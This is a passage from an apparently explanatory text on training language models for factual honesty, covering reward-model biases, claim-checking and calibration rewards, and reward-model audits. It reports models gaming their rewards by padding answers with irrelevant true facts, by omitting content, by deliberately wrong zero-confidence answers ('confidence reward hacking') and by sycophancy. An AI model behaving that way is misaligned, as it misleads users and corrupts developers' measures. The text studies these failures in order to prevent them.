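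All five reward models tested preferred a plainly stated wrong answer to a hedged wrong one. When the right answer was hedged, their accuracy at picking it fell by an average of 22.6%. The correction reduced this bias and made the remaining preference more sensible, since the models still preferred directness on questions where they had ranked the plain answers correctly but now preferred the hedged version on questions they had got wrong. Overall accuracy did not fall significantly. The method also reduced length bias but failed for sycophancy, perhaps because recognising sycophancy means relating the answer to what the user believes, and no single direction represents that.

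Crude corrections for length bias can backfire. An older reward model scored long answers higher, but several newer ones, whose developers had tried to remove that bias, had the opposite bias and sometimes scored a shorter wrong answer above a long correct one. In Sharma and colleagues' test, corrections competed much better with sycophantic replies when they included an explanation, which also made them longer. A length penalty could therefore remove the true answers most likely to beat a pleasing falsehood.

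### Checking claims against sources

A reward for accuracy can act against many kinds of falsehood at once, including those that a developer hasn't thought of. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, used an automatic checker that splits an answer into separate claims, searches Google for evidence on each, and has a language model decide whether the evidence supports it. They trained Llama 3.1 8B on several versions of the reward:

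$$R = \frac{F}{T+1} + \lambda\ln(1+F) + \mu W$$

$F$ is the number of supported claims and $T$ the number of all claims, so the first term rewards precision, while the second rewards detail. $W$ is 1 if an AI judge prefers the answer to one from the original model, and 0 otherwise. $\lambda$ and $\mu$ are weights. The table gives averages over six sets of questions. In the last column, 50% would mean that GPT-4o found the trained model as helpful as the original.

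| Reward | Claims supported | Supported claims per answer | Preferred to the original model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 45.0% | 23.5 | 50.0% |
| Precision only | 69.7% | 30.0 | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail | 74.5% | 38.3 | 36.9% |
| Precision and AI judge | 68.1% | 29.0 | 54.4% |

The most accurate model was the least helpful because it had learned to add true statements that had little to do with the question. In an early experiment, a model asked who Leon Wildes was replied that he was an immigration attorney and then recited facts about immigration law. Adding the judge's preference to the reward reduced accuracy only slightly and made the answers more helpful than the original model's, but it also brought back the risk that the judge favors flattery. No people checked these results, because human checking costs about $4 per answer.

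Other models exploited the same kind of reward by leaving things out. In *From Refuse to Richness*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) rewarded a small Qwen model only if every sentence in its answer was supported. The share of fully supported answers rose from 21% to 41%, but coverage of the key points a good answer should include fell from 46% to 33%. Rewarding key points alone raised coverage to 55% but cut fully supported answers to 10%. Combining the two rewards with a small one for relevance improved on the original model in both respects, with 27% of answers fully supported and 50% coverage. The combination also did better at creative writing, which the strict reward had damaged.

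The strict reward encourages short answers because each added claim is another chance to be wrong. If each claim independently has a 95% chance of being right, an answer with three claims is entirely right 86% of the time, and an answer with ten only 60% of the time. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) also uses an all-or-nothing reward, but relies on a suitable KL penalty to preserve the starting model's correct answers. A reward based on the share of false claims instead encourages padding, since a model can dilute one false claim with many trivial true ones. *Baichuan-M3* (2026), which describes a medical model, therefore weights claims by how much information they carry.

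*Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) separates precision, the share of an answer's claims that are true, from recall, the share of relevant facts that the answer includes. The earlier example of paltering misleads with true statements. It has perfect precision but poor recall, because it mentions wild behavior at birthday parties and omits the trials. A list of key points would expose the omission, as long as whoever wrote the list knew about the trials. In the Qwen experiment, other AI models wrote the lists. If they listed the sugar rush as a fact, an answer could lose points for leaving it out.

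Search results can also repeat popular misconceptions, so claim checking should work better against invented details, such as a study that doesn't exist, than against familiar errors. Some researchers avoid searching. *Features as Rewards* (2026) uses probes of a language model's internal activity to reward it for retracting or correcting details it invented, and reports 58% fewer invented details with best-of-32 sampling. This takes less computation than searching, but it can only help if the model's internal activity in some way reflects doubt about the false claim.

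### Known answers and honest confidence

Where the right answer is known, a program can compare it with the model's answer and give 1 point or none, so flattery, jargon and alarm earn nothing. This protection covers only what the program checks. Wang and colleagues point out in their survey of reward hacking that a program that checks only the final answer rewards a lucky guess with invented reasoning as highly as a sound solution. Accuracy on these questions also may not carry over to others. Chen and colleagues studied DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, two older models trained heavily on mathematics and programming, and found that the share of unsupported claims in their long factual answers was 10 and 13 percentage points higher than in those of comparable models without that training.

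This kind of reward also encourages guessing, because a wrong answer costs no more than an admission of ignorance. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) has the model state its confidence and includes that in the reward:

$$R = c - (q - c)^2$$

Here $c$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and $q$ is the stated confidence, from 0 to 1. The squared term is the Brier score. If a model has a 60% chance of being right but claims certainty, it scores 1 when right and -1 when wrong, for an average of 0.2. If it states 60%, it averages 0.36. A model with a chance $p$ of being right gets its highest average score, $p^2$, by stating $p$, so it also gains by choosing the answer most likely to be true. *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) derives the same formula by averaging over users with different tolerance for error.

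In tests on a range of datasets, the new reward kept accuracy high and made stated confidence match accuracy much more closely, whereas training on correctness alone made the match worse. The balance between the two terms matters because if a correct answer earned only 0.3 points, the honest 60% answer would average −0.06, while a deliberately wrong answer with a stated confidence of zero would score 0. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) calls this "confidence reward hacking", shows that it can happen with realistic data, and gives conditions for preventing it.

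Training a model to state its confidence honestly would remove one of the main cues that lead raters to approve falsehoods. But later training on approval may undo this if the reward model favors unhedged statements as strongly as the five that Fein and colleagues tested. A developer who trains a model to say "I'm about 60% sure" should also correct this bias in the reward model.

Most questions in conversation have no answer key. *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (2026) adapts the Bayesian truth serum, a method for getting honest answers from survey respondents, to train a model without one. The model answers a question several times and predicts each time how its other answers will be distributed. An answer gets a higher reward if it is more common than predicted, and the model is also rewarded for accurate predictions. This reduced sycophancy as much as training on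 the correct answers did. But all the tests used one dataset, and rewarding the predictions alone worked nearly as well, which is still unexplained. A misconception that appears in most of the model's answers could presumably survive this training.

### Auditing the reward model

Developers usually judge a reward model by its pairwise accuracy, the share of comparisons in which it gives the preferred answer a higher score. This measure can miss a lot of damage because it ignores how far apart the scores are. Suppose 75% of raters prefer one answer to another, so the best-fitting reward model scores it 1.10 points higher. If someone swaps 30% of the labels at random, that answer still wins 60% of the time. A reward model with enough data will still rank the pair correctly, but the gap shrinks to 0.41 points. Average score gaps therefore show damage that accuracy misses, as they did in Wu's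 label-swapping experiment.

Rising scores during optimization also don't show that a reward model is sound. Wu used the damaged reward models to choose among up to 64 answers to each of 200 prompts, and graded the choices with a reward model trained on the original labels. When half the training labels had been swapped, leaving no information about quality, the chosen answers were no better than random ones. The damaged model's own scores still rose steadily as the number of answers to choose from increased.

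Margins are much less useful for detecting credulity. If 75% of raters consistently prefer the false answer about sugar, it will lead by 1.10 points, which looks like a healthy margin. Comparing raters with one another won't help. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) points out that shared working conditions can bias raters in the same direction, and that checks based on their agreement don't remove this bias. An audit needs pairs of answers for which the developer already knows the truth, with separate sets for features such as agreement with the user, confidence, unsupported detail and alarm. Bhattacharjee and colleagues similarly recommend dividing the training data by whether the user was right, and giving more weight to neglected cases before training starts.

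To see which falsehoods are spreading, a developer can put the same test questions to the starting model and to versions from successive training stages, and count each kind of error. The change in log-odds is the most informative measure. In the idealised example, it equals the pressure multiplied by the reward gap, so by this measure false alarms grow twice as fast as agreement, even while they are still rare. Reliably detecting a rise from 2% to 4% takes about 1,100 answers from each version. Best-of-N sampling can preview the changes with less compute before any training, though it can miss rare errors.

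Developers can save effort by using an earlier version of a model to choose test questions for the finished one. *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* (2026) looked for the questions on which a finished model was most likely to change its answer under pressure from a user. For the open model Tülu 3 70B, 90% of the questions picked out by the version from the preceding training stage were among those questions, compared with only 50% of the questions picked out by a related model trained from the same base. However, questions chosen this way test only for sycophancy.

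The tools that count errors should also differ from those that supply the reward. Chen and colleagues trained with a faster version of their claim checker and used the original for the final measurements. This guards against quirks of the faster version, but not against popular errors that both versions may accept. People who know the subject should check a random sample of the answers that both versions pass.
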